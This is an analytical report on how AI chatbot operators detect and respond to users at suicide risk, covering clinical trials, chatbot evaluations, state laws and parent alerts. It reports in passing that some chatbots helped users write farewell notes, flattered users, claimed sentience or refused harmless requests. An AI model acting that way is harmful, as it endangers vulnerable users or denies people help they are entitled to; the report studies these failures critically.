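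This pattern doesn't prove that a disappointing programme caused the harm, because people may also drop out when their condition gets worse. But it could explain why only one programme had a clearly bad result. By Simon and Shortreed's figures, about 1,650 people tried the skills training and left within three months, compared with about 315 in care management.

Discouragement may not account for the full estimate. The skills group had about 44 more people who harmed themselves than the usual-care group. If all 44 were among the 1,650 who left early, the programme would have led nearly 3% of those people to harm themselves, roughly doubling the usual risk. A few videos and reminders seem unlikely to have had so large an effect. The true effect is probably smaller than 29%, but the trial still gives no reason to expect a benefit.

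The intervention may also have included too little of dialectical behaviour therapy. The full therapy combines individual and group sessions, and has reduced repeat self-harm in trials. The Mental Elf compares using four of its skills to taking a few items from a questionnaire and expecting them to work as well as the whole. Earlier trials also tested the therapy on volunteers, while Simon and colleagues offered their version to people who had not asked for it. The WISE Teens course also taught these skills to pupils who had not asked for them, and they became more depressed and anxious.

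Simon's explanation is that the programme could not detect how people were reacting. A therapist can see that a patient finds an exercise useless and try something else, but a scheduled reminder arrives however the patient reacts. Simon told the NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory that a team should not keep contacting a patient who finds the contact unhelpful, and called real-time feedback essential.

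### What the trial implies for flagged chatbot users

In *SPOT*, Simon recalls the cost calculation behind the trial. If a programme cut the share of patients who harmed themselves from 4% to 3%, it would prevent one case for every 100 people. Hospital care for a case cost about $9,000, so a health system could spend up to $90 per person and break even. That would pay for messages and a website but not for much therapy.

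Because a chatbot operator can send a message for a tiny fraction of $90, this reasoning would justify one for almost any benefit, but it leaves out the possibility that the message makes people worse. Applying OpenAI's weekly share to a billion people gives 1.5 million flagged users. If the result for skills training carried over to them, about 12,000 more would harm themselves over 18 months. There is no good reason to expect the same number among chatbot users, but a low price clearly does not make outreach safe.

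The trial most resembles a programme that an operator might build for flagged users, such as a series of check-ins, a short course in coping skills, or repeated reminders to finish a safety plan. Users would probably drop out of such a programme at least as fast as patients who knew that their own health system had sent the invitation. The trial least resembles a single banner, which appears once and requires no action.

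Unlike the skills programme, a chatbot gets a user's reply within seconds, so it could stop offering an exercise that the user finds useless. This advantage disappears if the operator sends fixed messages on a schedule or the model repeats the same advice after a refusal.

Chatbot users might also respond differently because they have less support elsewhere. SPRC's *Outreach Programs vs. Usual Care for Self-Harm Prevention* notes that every patient in the trial had access to specialist mental health care, and that the results might differ for people without it. Because such people have nothing else, they could gain more from simple help but also be hurt more by a disappointing programme.

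Simon and colleagues concluded that these two low-intensity programmes did not help, particularly when offered to everyone who reported frequent suicidal thoughts. But they also wrote that their findings "do not argue against systematic efforts to identify and address suicide risk" (quoted in Psychiatric News, 2022).

### Veterans chosen by an algorithm

Asking patients about suicidal thoughts misses many of those who die by suicide. McCarthy's *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention* reports that 72% of suicides among Veterans Health Administration patients occurred in people whose answers to the same questionnaire item had not indicated such thoughts. Since 2017 the organisation has therefore also run REACH VET, which uses an algorithm to estimate risk from medical records. Each month it selects the 0.1% of patients at each facility with the highest estimated risk. A coordinator informs each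 patient's clinician, who reviews the patient's care and contacts the patient to discuss possible improvements.

This is much more intensive than a set of online messages because it puts a flagged person in contact with a clinician who can change their treatment. Staff also had to learn to use it. In March 2017 they tried to contact only 43% of the patients the algorithm had flagged, but by September 2021 they tried to contact 99% and reached 89% of those.

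Such a programme is hard to evaluate because it selects people at their worst, and many would improve anyway. McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, found that the share of flagged patients with a recorded suicide attempt fell by 10 percentage points between the six months before the flag and the six months after it. They also found that the share fell by 7 points among patients whom REACH VET's algorithm would have flagged in 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed.

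McCarthy and colleagues also looked at patients just below the cut-off, to allow for other changes over the years. The share among these patients fell by 4 points while REACH VET was running and by 3 points before it. The improvement associated with the programme is therefore (10 − 4) − (7 − 3), or 2 percentage points. An operator that measured only its flagged users before and after would have credited the programme with the full 10-point fall.

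The table shows the main results over six months, after adjustment for age and sex.

| Outcome | Change associated with REACH VET |
|---|---|
| Completed outpatient appointments | 0.31 more per patient |
| New safety plan, among patients without a recent one | 8 percentage points more likely |
| Psychiatric hospital admissions | 0.08 fewer per patient |
| Days with an emergency department visit | 0.03 fewer per patient |
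| Recorded suicide attempt | 5 percentage points less likely |
| Death by suicide | No clear change |

There is better evidence that suicide attempts fell than of how far they fell. The estimate is 2 points before adjustment and 5 points after, a surprisingly large change given that the adjustment was only for age and sex. For most outcomes, the groups were also already on slightly different trends before the flag.

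A longer follow-up didn't find fewer deaths either. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, estimated that the risk of suicide was 18% higher than expected after six months, 25% higher after 12 and 8% lower after 24. All three differences could be due to chance. At 24 months, the data fit anything from a fall of about a third to a rise of about a quarter. Dent and colleagues calculate that detecting a 10% difference over a year would take about 1.4 million patients.

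They also suggest that the programme may help some people more than others. People who die by suicide tend to be older than those who survive an attempt, and a larger share of them are men. A programme could therefore prevent many attempts among the people most likely to survive one, with little effect on deaths. A chatbot operator that treats fewer reported attempts as evidence of lives saved could be wrong for the same reason.

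REACH VET flagged a group small enough for clinicians to contact nearly everyone in it, but most suicides were bound to happen outside that group, so the program could not have greatly reduced the total even if it had prevented every suicide within it. When researchers first developed the method, the 0.1% of patients with the highest predicted risk died by suicide at about 30 times the average rate, which would amount to only about 3% of all suicides. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET* reports that the model missed 98.1% of the patients who died by suicide in the study's data. McCarthy notes that a new version of the algorithm came into use in June 2025, so the figure may have changed.

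### Tests with people flagged online

The trial closest to a test of a chatbot safeguard took place on Koko, a nonprofit mental health platform with a safety plan that Anthropic's Claude links to. *Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr* explains that Koko uses messaging apps and social networks to offer support from other users, crisis help and short self-guided exercises.

In *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention Platform*, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock tested whether a short automated message could persuade people in a crisis to use the services the Koko app recommended. Koko randomly assigned users to a group when they opened the app. According to the trial's registration, *Brief Online Help-seeking Barrier Reduction Intervention*, they entered the study only if classifiers later flagged one of their posts as a sign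 of a crisis. Everyone flagged got a list of crisis services, and half also got a message about common reasons for not using them.

Only about 22% of people in a crisis said they were very likely to use crisis services. Many said that they just wanted to chat or that their thoughts were too intense. A few hours later, people who had received the extra message reported 23% higher use of these services than those who had not.

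This trial is useful evidence for chatbots because it tested one small change to a referral, with automated flags and no human reviewer. But only about 41% of participants answered the follow-up, and those who had called a crisis line may have been more willing to answer. The outcome was also self-reported, and calling a crisis line doesn't always help. The trial therefore supports including a sentence or two about barriers in a referral, but doesn't show that this prevents suicide attempts.

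In a later Koko trial, Cohen, Dobias and colleagues (2023) tested a *single-session intervention*, a brief exercise completed in one sitting. They randomised young adults whose messages suggested a crisis to either the usual list of services or a guided exercise of about a minute. The exercise group reported a larger fall in hopelessness ten minutes later. That early improvement may not mean less self-harm later. Simon and colleagues followed their patients for 18 months, and many of those who harmed themselves in that time might also have felt a little better ten minutes after the first video.

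Longer single sessions have stronger evidence. *Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr* cites a randomised trial of 2,452 adolescents in which an online session of 20 to 30 minutes did better than a comparison session. However, those adolescents had volunteered for a study, unlike people whose posts set off a classifier. A single session also has an end, so people are less likely to feel they have failed to finish a programme.

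Koko also faced criticism over consent. An article in Motherboard, quoted on downes.ca, reported that Koko had run an experiment as "nonhuman subjects research", which left participants without some of the usual protections for safety and privacy. Experts' descriptions ranged from "distasteful" to "inexcusable". Koko's founder, Rob Morris, replied that social media companies do too little for users at risk, and that asking for consent might have discouraged people from taking part. Simon and colleagues also assigned patients before asking them, but people offered a programme learned that it was research and that they could refuse.

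Search engines can reach people even earlier, because a search about suicide can trigger an advertisement for help. Onie and colleagues (2023) randomised which of several such advertisements people saw on Google. They measured engagement with the advertisements, so their results can help in choosing a message's wording but can't show whether anyone was safer afterwards. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, note that only a minority of people who see a crisis line's details during a search about suicide go on to call it.

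Nepal and colleagues also examined how chatbots respond when a user turns down a referral. In September 2026, they ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, in which a simulated user refused a recommendation to seek outside help. Only 2% of the replies that again urged the user to get help asked what was stopping them, even though the first Koko trial had found that addressing people's reasons for not seeking help might increase the use of crisis services. Koko used a fixed message, but a chatbot could ask about a user's own reasons and respond to them. Nepal and colleagues write that researchers have not yet tested which ways of continuing the conversation best support people in seeking help.

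## Designing what every user gets

When a user first mentions suicide, the first protection is the chatbot's reply. Operators train their models to notice the distress, withhold information about methods, and point the person to human help. The training must also keep the model useful to people who ask about suicide for other reasons.

### Training the default behaviour

OpenAI writes detailed guides to good and bad replies, trains the model on them, and measures how often it complies. More than 170 clinicians helped with an October 2025 update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI estimated that the update and other new safeguards cut replies that broke its guidelines on suicide and self-harm by 65% in ordinary use. On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, 91% of the new model's replies complied, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System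 Card* shows that the score for replies to users becoming emotionally reliant on the chatbot rose more, from 51% to 98%, between the August and October versions. Retraining can therefore change how a chatbot treats all its users within weeks.

These scores measure compliance with rules that OpenAI wrote, and they don't show whether anyone was safer. The clinicians who rated replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so a competent clinician might defend some replies counted as failures.

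Anthropic published similar results in December 2025. Its Claude 4.5 models responded appropriately to about 99% of single messages that clearly signalled risk, and refused fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests, such as questions about research on suicide prevention. Longer conversations were harder, with Claude Opus 4.5 handling 86% of them appropriately and the older Opus 4.1 handling 56%. Anthropic also had newer models continue real conversations, some of which had gone badly, between distressed users and older Claude models. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 91% of these and Opus 4.1 in 36%.

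Newer figures come from *system cards*, the safety reports that developers publish with their models. The table shows results Anthropic published in September 2026 for Claude with and without its *system prompt*, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation on claude.ai.

| Model | Long conversations handled appropriately, no system prompt | The same, on claude.ai | Harmless requests refused, no system prompt | The same, on claude.ai |
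|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 60% (±14) | 94% (±7) | 0% | 0.45% |
| Opus 5 | 69% (±9) | 90% (±9) | 0.09% | 0.45% |
| Sonnet 5 | 63% (±10) | 90% (±6) | 0.15% | 0.45% |
| Fable 5 | 58% (±14) | 100% | 0% | 0.43% |

The instructions raised the share of conversations that went well by 21 to 42 percentage points, and raised refusals of harmless requests by less than half a point. If ten million people a week each asked one harmless question about suicide (an invented number), a refusal rate of 0.45% would mean 45,000 refusals a week. That seems a modest drawback compared with the improvement in conversations with people at risk. Refusals aren't the only drawback, though, because a model can answer a historian's question and still attach a helpline number that the historian didn't want.

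Anthropic revises its tests between releases, so the 60% for Fable 5.1 and the 86% for Opus 4.5 aren't comparable. When it released Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic did acknowledge that the model had got worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and said that changes to the system prompt had largely dealt with this.

Anthropic's reviewers also read the conversations behind the September scores and found that Fable 5.1's underlying model asked users directly about suicidal thoughts more often than its predecessor. But in replies that otherwise discouraged self-harm and recommended human support, it sometimes accepted self-harm as a way of coping or reinforced a user's fears about seeking help. Anthropic partly fixed these faults by adding wording to the system prompt. A company that builds its own app on Claude has to write comparable instructions itself. If it doesn't, its users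 may get responses closer to those measured in the first column of the table.

Transluce, which tested models from several developers, found instead that consumer chatbots were generally no safer than the same models without the app, apart from their banners with crisis resources. The two sets of tests used different simulated users and scored different behaviours, and Transluce's finding covers more than one company, so a system prompt could matter a great deal for Claude and very little for other companies' models. Transluce also found that many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. For example, a few models still helped users write farewell notes.

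OpenAI's most detailed recent account, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), reports gains over the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in conversations where the danger becomes clear only from several messages taken together. GPT-6 Astra was also less likely to refuse harmless requests or add judgemental caveats. By OpenAI's measures, greater safety didn't require more caution towards everyone else.

### Noticing a crisis and acting on it

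Outside researchers have set standards that go beyond avoiding a bad reply. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a test from the company Scale AI, scored 25 models on 718 conversations. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages. A language model drafted a checklist for each conversation, which the clinicians and counsellors revised. Three other language models then judged whether each final reply met the items on its checklist.

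The best model met 88% of the criteria, weighted by importance, and the median model met 71%. Models were better at restraint than at active help. The median scores were 98% for not moralising, 95% for avoiding harmful content, 70% for offering useful resources and 46% for calming the situation.

In 35% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it missed at least one step that the clinicians wanted it to take towards getting the person help. Rein and colleagues checked 200 of the conversations with a missed step and found that 77% named a crisis line or emergency service, while 5.5% offered no route to human help. That 5.5% is equivalent to about 2% of all recognised crises. Most of the other failures were generic or incomplete guidance, such as a helpline number without the safety step that the situation called for.

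Rein and colleagues also gave no credit when the model had offered a route to help earlier in the conversation but left it out of the final reply. This happened in about one in eight of the 200 conversations, although a person who had already seen a phone number twice might not have wanted it a third time.

Models met every criterion for recognising the crisis in only about two-thirds of the conversations, which may be the more serious problem. The standard for recognition is also uncertain, because clinicians agreed less about it than about anything else. Some expected the reply to name the distress, while others accepted one that showed understanding without naming it.

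Rein and colleagues then tested whether models could recognize what they had left out. They showed each model its reply beside one that met the missed criterion, and asked which was the better message to send. The models usually chose their own reply, even when they could correctly identify which one met the criterion. Where the missing item was a resource, they explicitly defended leaving it out 39% of the time. They may sometimes have been right, because a person in a crisis may not read a long reply. The top model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, wrote replies with a median length of 747 words, compared with 320 for the models as a group, and adjusting for length moved it from first place to seventh.

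*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in 32,555 conversations between 18 chatbots and simulated teenagers. Clinicians wrote 106 situations, and each had several versions in which the teenager accepted help, turned it down, hid something or argued. The study ran the conversations with no added instructions, then with a prompt that gave the user's age range and told the model to put safety first.

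| What the chatbot failed to do | No added instructions | With the teen prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria together | 43% | 25% |
| Avoid encouraging emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Respond to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |

These failure rates are higher than a single teenager would encounter, because a chatbot failed a criterion if it failed in any version of a situation. The contrast between the rows is more informative. The prompt told the model to avoid emotional dependence, and the model mostly did. But an instruction to prioritise safety doesn't help much if the model doesn't recognise a vague remark as a warning.

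Some of the chatbots save the reasoning they produce before replying, which shows where replies go wrong. At the start of a conversation, 30% of the warning signs a teenager had mentioned appeared in the reasoning but were not treated as a risk. When a risk was identified in the reasoning but a necessary step was put off, the explanation was almost always that the teenager had refused help. When the reasoning included every step the criterion required, only 14% of replies failed.

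Operators therefore have to decide how a chatbot should respond when someone refuses to contact a helpline. Repeating the number can feel like nagging, but dropping the subject leaves the person without help. The chatbot could instead ask what is putting them off, which Nepal and colleagues found that chatbots hardly ever do. This behavior would be easy to train for and test.

Models also have more trouble with indirect signs in other evaluations. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes tests by the company mpathic in which models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than less clear cases. They did less well with eating disorders, missing subtle but critical clues.

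Training a model to react to fainter warning signs will make it react to more people who are fine. Many evaluations give these false alarms little weight. The rubric in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* rates needless safety questions as a fault with low potential for harm and a missed warning sign as one with high potential. That is sensible for a single conversation, but nearly all users of a general chatbot are not in crisis, so operators need to count the minor faults as well as the serious ones.

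### Break reminders and notices that the user is talking to an AI

Break reminders are popular, but the evidence for them is weak. No operator seems to have published a trial comparing users who saw them with users who didn't. OpenAI announced its reminders without data on their effect, and its later figure on teenagers who paused doesn't measure that effect either.

A similar safeguard on social media had little effect. TikTok gave teenagers a default limit of 60 minutes a day, after which they had to enter a passcode to keep watching. Average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to internal documents that NPR reported in 2024. A message that users can dismiss is less of an obstacle than a passcode, so it may have even less effect.

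Even if a reminder shortened conversations, it might not make anyone safer. A 2025 study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab followed 981 chatbot users for four weeks. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it. But the participants chose how much to use it, and loneliness could have led them to use it more.

A reminder barely inconveniences most users, but it could do harm if it interrupts someone who is explaining why they want to die. An operator could withhold the reminder during such conversations, but it would need a classifier to detect them, so the reminder would depend on the same imperfect flags as a targeted safeguard.

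Legislators who require chatbots to notify users that they are talking to an AI hope to prevent deception and unhealthy attachment. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study how people use companion chatbots, argued against these notices in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* (2026). They point out that most people who seek out a chatbot for company already know it isn't human, and that knowing this doesn't stop them from becoming attached. Some people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them or gossip. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry that a notice could deepen an isolated person's distress by reminding them that their one source of comfort can't be a real companion, and in the worst case contribute to suicidal thoughts.

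Nobody has tested this on people at risk, but some experimental evidence supports the first part of the mechanism. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) found that AI-written messages made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but that people felt less heard when they believed a message came from an AI. Participants received a single reply, and most had no relationship with the chatbot to lose. The result suggests that a label removes some comfort, but it is not evidence about whether that loss is dangerous.

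Notices could do more good for users who have lost track of what the chatbot is. A notice every few hours would contradict a chatbot that had claimed to be sentient, as some did in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals*, but the claim would remain in the conversation. Training the model not to claim sentience addresses the problem directly, with no downside for other users. The teen prompt in SAFE-Teen goes partway toward this by telling chatbots to explain that they aren't human. Emotional dependence fell with that prompt, but its many other instructions could also explain the fall.

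In Rein and colleagues' test, the median model met only 8% of the criteria for safety disclaimers, though one model met 85%. But even clinicians disagreed about when a reply should include a disclaimer, and their agreement on these criteria was only 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Every conversation also had such a criterion largely because the software that drafted the checklists added one. The low scores are therefore poor evidence that chatbots need to add more disclaimers.

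### Refusing to discuss suicide

Some operators have gone further than withholding information about methods and ended the conversation whenever suicide comes up, leaving only a referral.

Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, call this avoidance and consider it unacceptable. They cite estimates that 13 to 17 million US adults use general chatbots for mental health support. For some of them, the chatbot is the only listener available. A helpline number is of little use to someone who has had a bad experience with helplines. A teenager talking about their distress for the first time may take a standard message as a rejection and not try again.

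They blame avoidance on companies' fear of lawsuits and propose *safe harbours*, which would protect a company from liability if it could show that its chatbot followed agreed guidelines for crisis support.

One proposal is for chatbots to respond as teachers and religious leaders do after training in suicide prevention, rather than avoid the subject. The chatbot would ask directly about risk, stay in the conversation, and work out a realistic next step with the user, perhaps by rehearsing a call to a crisis line. It would also tell the user that trained people are more reliable, and recommend emergency care when necessary, even if the user objected.

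The paper describes a plausible harm but offers little direct evidence of it. It cites a survey in which most people who had used a chatbot during a crisis wanted as much help as possible and worried less about harm. That group probably underrepresents people who had found chatbots useless or frightening. The evidence for the paper's alternative is also limited. QPR, the staff training in the SEYLE trial, is a programme of this kind, and its effect on suicide attempts could have been due to chance. Several of the authors work or have worked for Microsoft, which would benefit from a safe harbour, and two work for a company that sells suicide prevention training.

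The case for strict limits is serious, particularly for children. Common Sense Media, a US children's advocacy group, worked with Stanford psychiatrists to test leading chatbots and in November 2025 advised teenagers not to use them for mental health support. One argument for such limits is that a chatbot's replies can start well but get worse as a conversation goes on. In a study by Rein and colleagues, trained testers held 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. The testers were trying to provoke failures, and 18 of the conversations contained at least one, most often flattery or excessive agreement.

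A chatbot that continues a conversation can also fail to keep to its limits. Mock and colleagues found in SAFE-Teen that when simulated teenagers argued with a chatbot's refusal to diagnose them, the failure rate on that criterion rose by 12 percentage points. Ending the conversation avoids this risk. Kaveladze and colleagues partly accept this concern, since they limit their proposal to adults and older adolescents and want stricter safeguards for younger children.

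Whether strict limits protect users depends mainly on what people do after a chatbot turns them away. The limits help if most people then call a friend or a helpline, but if most close the window and stay alone, the limits take away the only conversation they were going to have. No operator has published data on this, although a company that changed its policy could at least count how many users followed the referral link and how many came back.

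For adults, the case for blanket refusal has weakened as models have improved. Transluce found almost no cases of recent models endorsing or facilitating suicide. Models in DistressBench scored about as well when a user's harmful intent was explicit as when it was unclear, so they weren't falling back on refusal. An operator can have its chatbot withhold information about suicide methods and keep talking about everything else.

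Crude filters can still cause unintended avoidance. One model in Rein and colleagues' test returned an empty reply in 7.5% of conversations. The rate was 34% in conversations where the user was becoming more agitated, but under 1% in those about planning a suicide. A test that rewarded refusals would have scored all of these empty replies as successes.

### What New York and California require

New York and California have turned several of these measures into law. Both laws cover *companion* chatbots, which sustain something like a personal relationship with the user. New York's definition covers systems that remember earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. California's law, SB 243, covers systems that can meet a user's social needs over many conversations, but exempts those used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity.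 Neither law names general-purpose chatbots, but ChatGPT and its rivals can do most of what the definitions describe.

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | November 2025 | January 2026 |
| Notice that the chatbot isn't human | Every user, at the start of a conversation (once a day is enough) and every three hours after that | Any user who could reasonably mistake it for a person, and every user known to be a minor |
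| Break reminder | Not required | Users known to be minors, at least every three hours, with a repeat of the AI notice |
| After a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | A referral to crisis services | A referral to crisis services, under a protocol that the operator must publish |
| Enforcement | The state attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

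Most people will never see a repeated notice, because the interval is three hours. OpenAI says that teenagers use ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average. The rule affects only people who talk for hours. Harmful replies may be concentrated in those long conversations, but Laestadius and Campos-Castillo would also expect to find isolated users there, whom a notice could hurt. California's version for adults avoids some of that risk, because an operator doesn't have to tell people what they already know.

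Washington and Oregon followed in 2026 with companion chatbot laws that require similar notices and crisis protocols and take effect in January 2027. Washington's law shortens the interval between notices to one hour for minors.

The New York and California laws require a referral after a disclosure but don't require the chatbot to continue the conversation. An operator would probably comply if its chatbot gave a helpline number and ended the conversation every time. California's law may even encourage this, because it requires operators to have a protocol that prevents the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and users can sue over violations. A safe harbour like the one Kaveladze and colleagues propose would reduce that incentive only if its guidelines required more than a referral.

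From July 2027, California will also require operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. That number will rise if more users are in distress, if detection improves, or if the chatbot starts sending helpline numbers to people who don't need them, such as novelists. The state won't be able to tell which of these caused an increase without knowing how many referrals went to people who needed them.

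## Designing the response to flagged users

A well-trained model can help anyone who tells it they are in distress. Flagging a user lets the operator do more, from showing a banner to calling the police. How far the operator should go depends on how likely the flag is to be right.

### How sure an operator needs to be

Let *p* be the probability that a flagged user is a true case. A response brings a benefit *B* if the user is a true case and does harm *C* if not. It is worthwhile on average when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which gives a simple threshold:

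*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

The table applies this to three responses, with invented values for *B* and *C*. The last column assumes that 15 of every 100 flags are correct, as in the earlier example of a general chatbot.

| Response | Harm to someone who doesn't need it (*C*) | Benefit to someone who does (*B*) | Act if the probability is above | Net benefit from 100 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banner | 1 | 100 | 1% | +1,415 |
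| Alert to a relative | 10 | 100 | 9% | +650 |
| Police visit | 50 | 100 | 33% | −2,750 |

These flags justify the banner but not the police visit. An operator therefore needs a separate threshold for each response.

The result depends on the ratio of *B* to *C*, which nobody has measured for any of these responses. Most people who see a banner probably ignore it, and *B* is an average that includes them. If a banner helped a person in danger only five times as much as it bothered someone who wasn't, its threshold would be 17%, and a flag that is right 15% of the time would no longer justify it.

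Operators should also count only the benefit each response adds to those already in place. If the banner has already provided 60 of the 100 units of benefit that an alert to a relative would bring, the alert adds only 40, and its threshold rises from 9% to 20%.

*B* can even be negative. In the trial by Simon and colleagues, an online skills course seemed to increase self-harm among people who had frequent suicidal thoughts. Even a perfectly accurate flag can't justify a response that makes true cases worse.

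What counts as a true case also depends on the response. It could be anyone who might want a helpline number if the response is a banner, but it should be someone in danger within hours if the response is a police visit. The 15% refers to people who show signs of planning or intent, and only some of them are in immediate danger, so the argument for sending the police is weaker than it appears in the table.

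### Banners, rerouting and safety summaries

Anthropic has set a low threshold for showing Claude's banner. *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that the company would "rather offer support when it's not needed" than miss someone who could use it. According to Anthropic's published protocol, its systems also look for users who are worried about somebody else. The banner links to local helplines and to a safety plan from Koko that takes about five minutes. Using them doesn't affect the user's account, and Anthropic doesn't send conversations to the helplines or Koko.

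The banner doesn't reappear for about two hours after a user sees it. This keeps *C* low for people who set off the classifier repeatedly. A crime writer would see it about four times in an eight-hour day instead of after every violent scene. But a person who mentions feeling hopeless at nine o'clock and describes a plan at ten wouldn't get a second banner and would have to rely on Claude's reply.

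OpenAI also changes which model answers. In September 2025 it planned to send conversations flagged for acute distress to its *reasoning models*, which work through a problem before replying, whatever model the user had chosen. In its tests, these models had followed safety rules more consistently, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Adds Parental Controls and Crisis Routing to ChatGPT*. The Decoder describes the resulting "safety router" as sending emotional requests to more restrictive models. Many more people make emotional requests than are in a crisis, so someone upset about a break-up may get a more guarded answer than they wanted. Rerouting also helps less as the default model improves.

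OpenAI gives ChatGPT short notes on safety context, called *safety summaries*, which can help it connect warning signs from different conversations. A question that looks harmless may be worrying if the same person wrote about wanting to die the day before. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), a specially trained model writes the summaries. The company keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

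Combining signs helps identify true cases. Suppose a user's initial odds of being a true case are 1 to 666, and each of two signs is 20 times as common among true cases as among other people (a likelihood ratio of 20). One sign raises the probability to about 3%. If the signs are independent, both together raise it to about 38%. Real signs often overlap, so the second usually adds less, but it could still justify a stronger response.

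OpenAI reported that its updates improved safe responses by 50% in long single conversations about suicide and self-harm. It didn't give the starting rate, so the figure doesn't show how many replies still fail. In ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries. That suggests a low *C* for most people, but the summaries didn't get a perfect accuracy score, so some users will get cautious replies because of something they never said.

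### When the user declines help

A user can refuse any of these responses. Nepal and colleagues simulated users who turned down every referral, and counted how many refusals it took before each chatbot stopped recommending outside help. All 17 chatbots gave a referral at first, nearly always in the first reply, but they differed widely from one another after that.

Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after one refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually continued through all ten. Eight of the 17 models stopped after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. For all five chatbots tested in two versions, the newer version stopped sooner.

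Some chatbots kept asking about the user's safety after they stopped recommending help. The Claude models asked in nearly every reply after the user refused a referral. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help but rarely asked about safety once the user had changed the subject. The chatbots that stopped recommending help sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support, which could make it easier for the user to avoid telling anyone else.

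The chatbots responded to how serious the situation was, but unevenly. Users who had expressed suicidal intent were far more likely to get another referral after they changed the subject than users who had expressed a passive wish to be dead. But when users refused referrals, the chatbots stopped offering them after only about one more refusal from the first group than from the second.

These tests used the models without system prompts, banners or any other part of a consumer app. The simulated users also refused help in the same words every time, whereas real people hesitate and explain. Nobody knows how many times a chatbot should repeat a referral. Instead of leaving this to the model, an operator could use a separate system to record that a user at high risk has declined help, and prompt the chatbot to ask why or return to the subject later.

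### Alerts to parents

Alerting another person takes some of the decision away from the user. OpenAI began sending alerts to parents in September 2025. Software flags a teenager's conversation, trained staff review it, and the parent gets an email, text message or phone notification if the staff see signs of acute distress. OpenAI accepts that some alerts will be mistaken, because it thinks it is better to alert a parent "than to stay silent" (*Introducing parental controls*, 2025). It added alerts about eating disorders in August 2026, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

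Human review can make an alert worthwhile when the flag alone would not. Suppose 15 of every 100 flags are right, and reviewers confirm 90% of the true cases and dismiss 90% of the false alarms. For every 100 flags, they would send about 22 alerts, and 61% of those would be right. They would also dismiss the flags of one or two teenagers who were in danger.

Tests by Common Sense Media suggest that the system misses far more than that. Its testers created more than a dozen ChatGPT accounts for invented teenagers and linked each one to a parent's account. *ChatGPT for Teens* reports that no parent account received an alert, even though the testers wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for between five minutes and an hour.

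OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and updated its help page to say so. Common Sense Media then found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, but it didn't say how many of each. If six accounts had been linked for long enough (an invented figure) and all six failed, the system could still work up to 39% of the time, which would be a poor rate for such explicit messages.

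The testers received four alerts in longer tests on other accounts. Before ChatGPT for Teens launched, they sent 990 prompts from one account over several weeks and received two alerts, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after it. After the launch, they sent 450 prompts from another account and received two more, each within an hour of testing on the subject.

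The headline figure in Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) may make the system look worse than it is. Psychiatrists judged that 251 of those prompts called for a crisis resource, but a parent doesn't need 251 alerts about one child. The new accounts that produced no alerts are stronger evidence of a problem.

Common Sense Media concludes that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. Waiting for several signs is a reasonable way to avoid false alarms when each sign is vague. But one explicit statement can justify an alert under any sensible threshold, and a system that waits for more will miss a teenager who discloses a crisis for the first time. In separate tests of mental health apps for teenagers, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes, though those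 apps have far fewer users, which makes calls much easier to staff.

The alerts that did arrive didn't include the time of the conversation. A parent who reads one in the morning can't tell whether their child was in distress an hour ago or the previous evening.

Alerts also reach only parents who have linked their account to their child's. OpenAI had not disclosed how many accounts were linked, according to Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*. Even a correct alert could harm a child who lives with an abusive parent, as one of the testers' invented teenagers did.

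### Trusted Contact

Adults can avoid that danger by choosing who gets the alert. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, the person a user names must accept within a week. Trusted Contact works only on personal accounts, not workplace or university ones. No one reviews the conversation or sends an alert unless ChatGPT has first told the user that this may happen.

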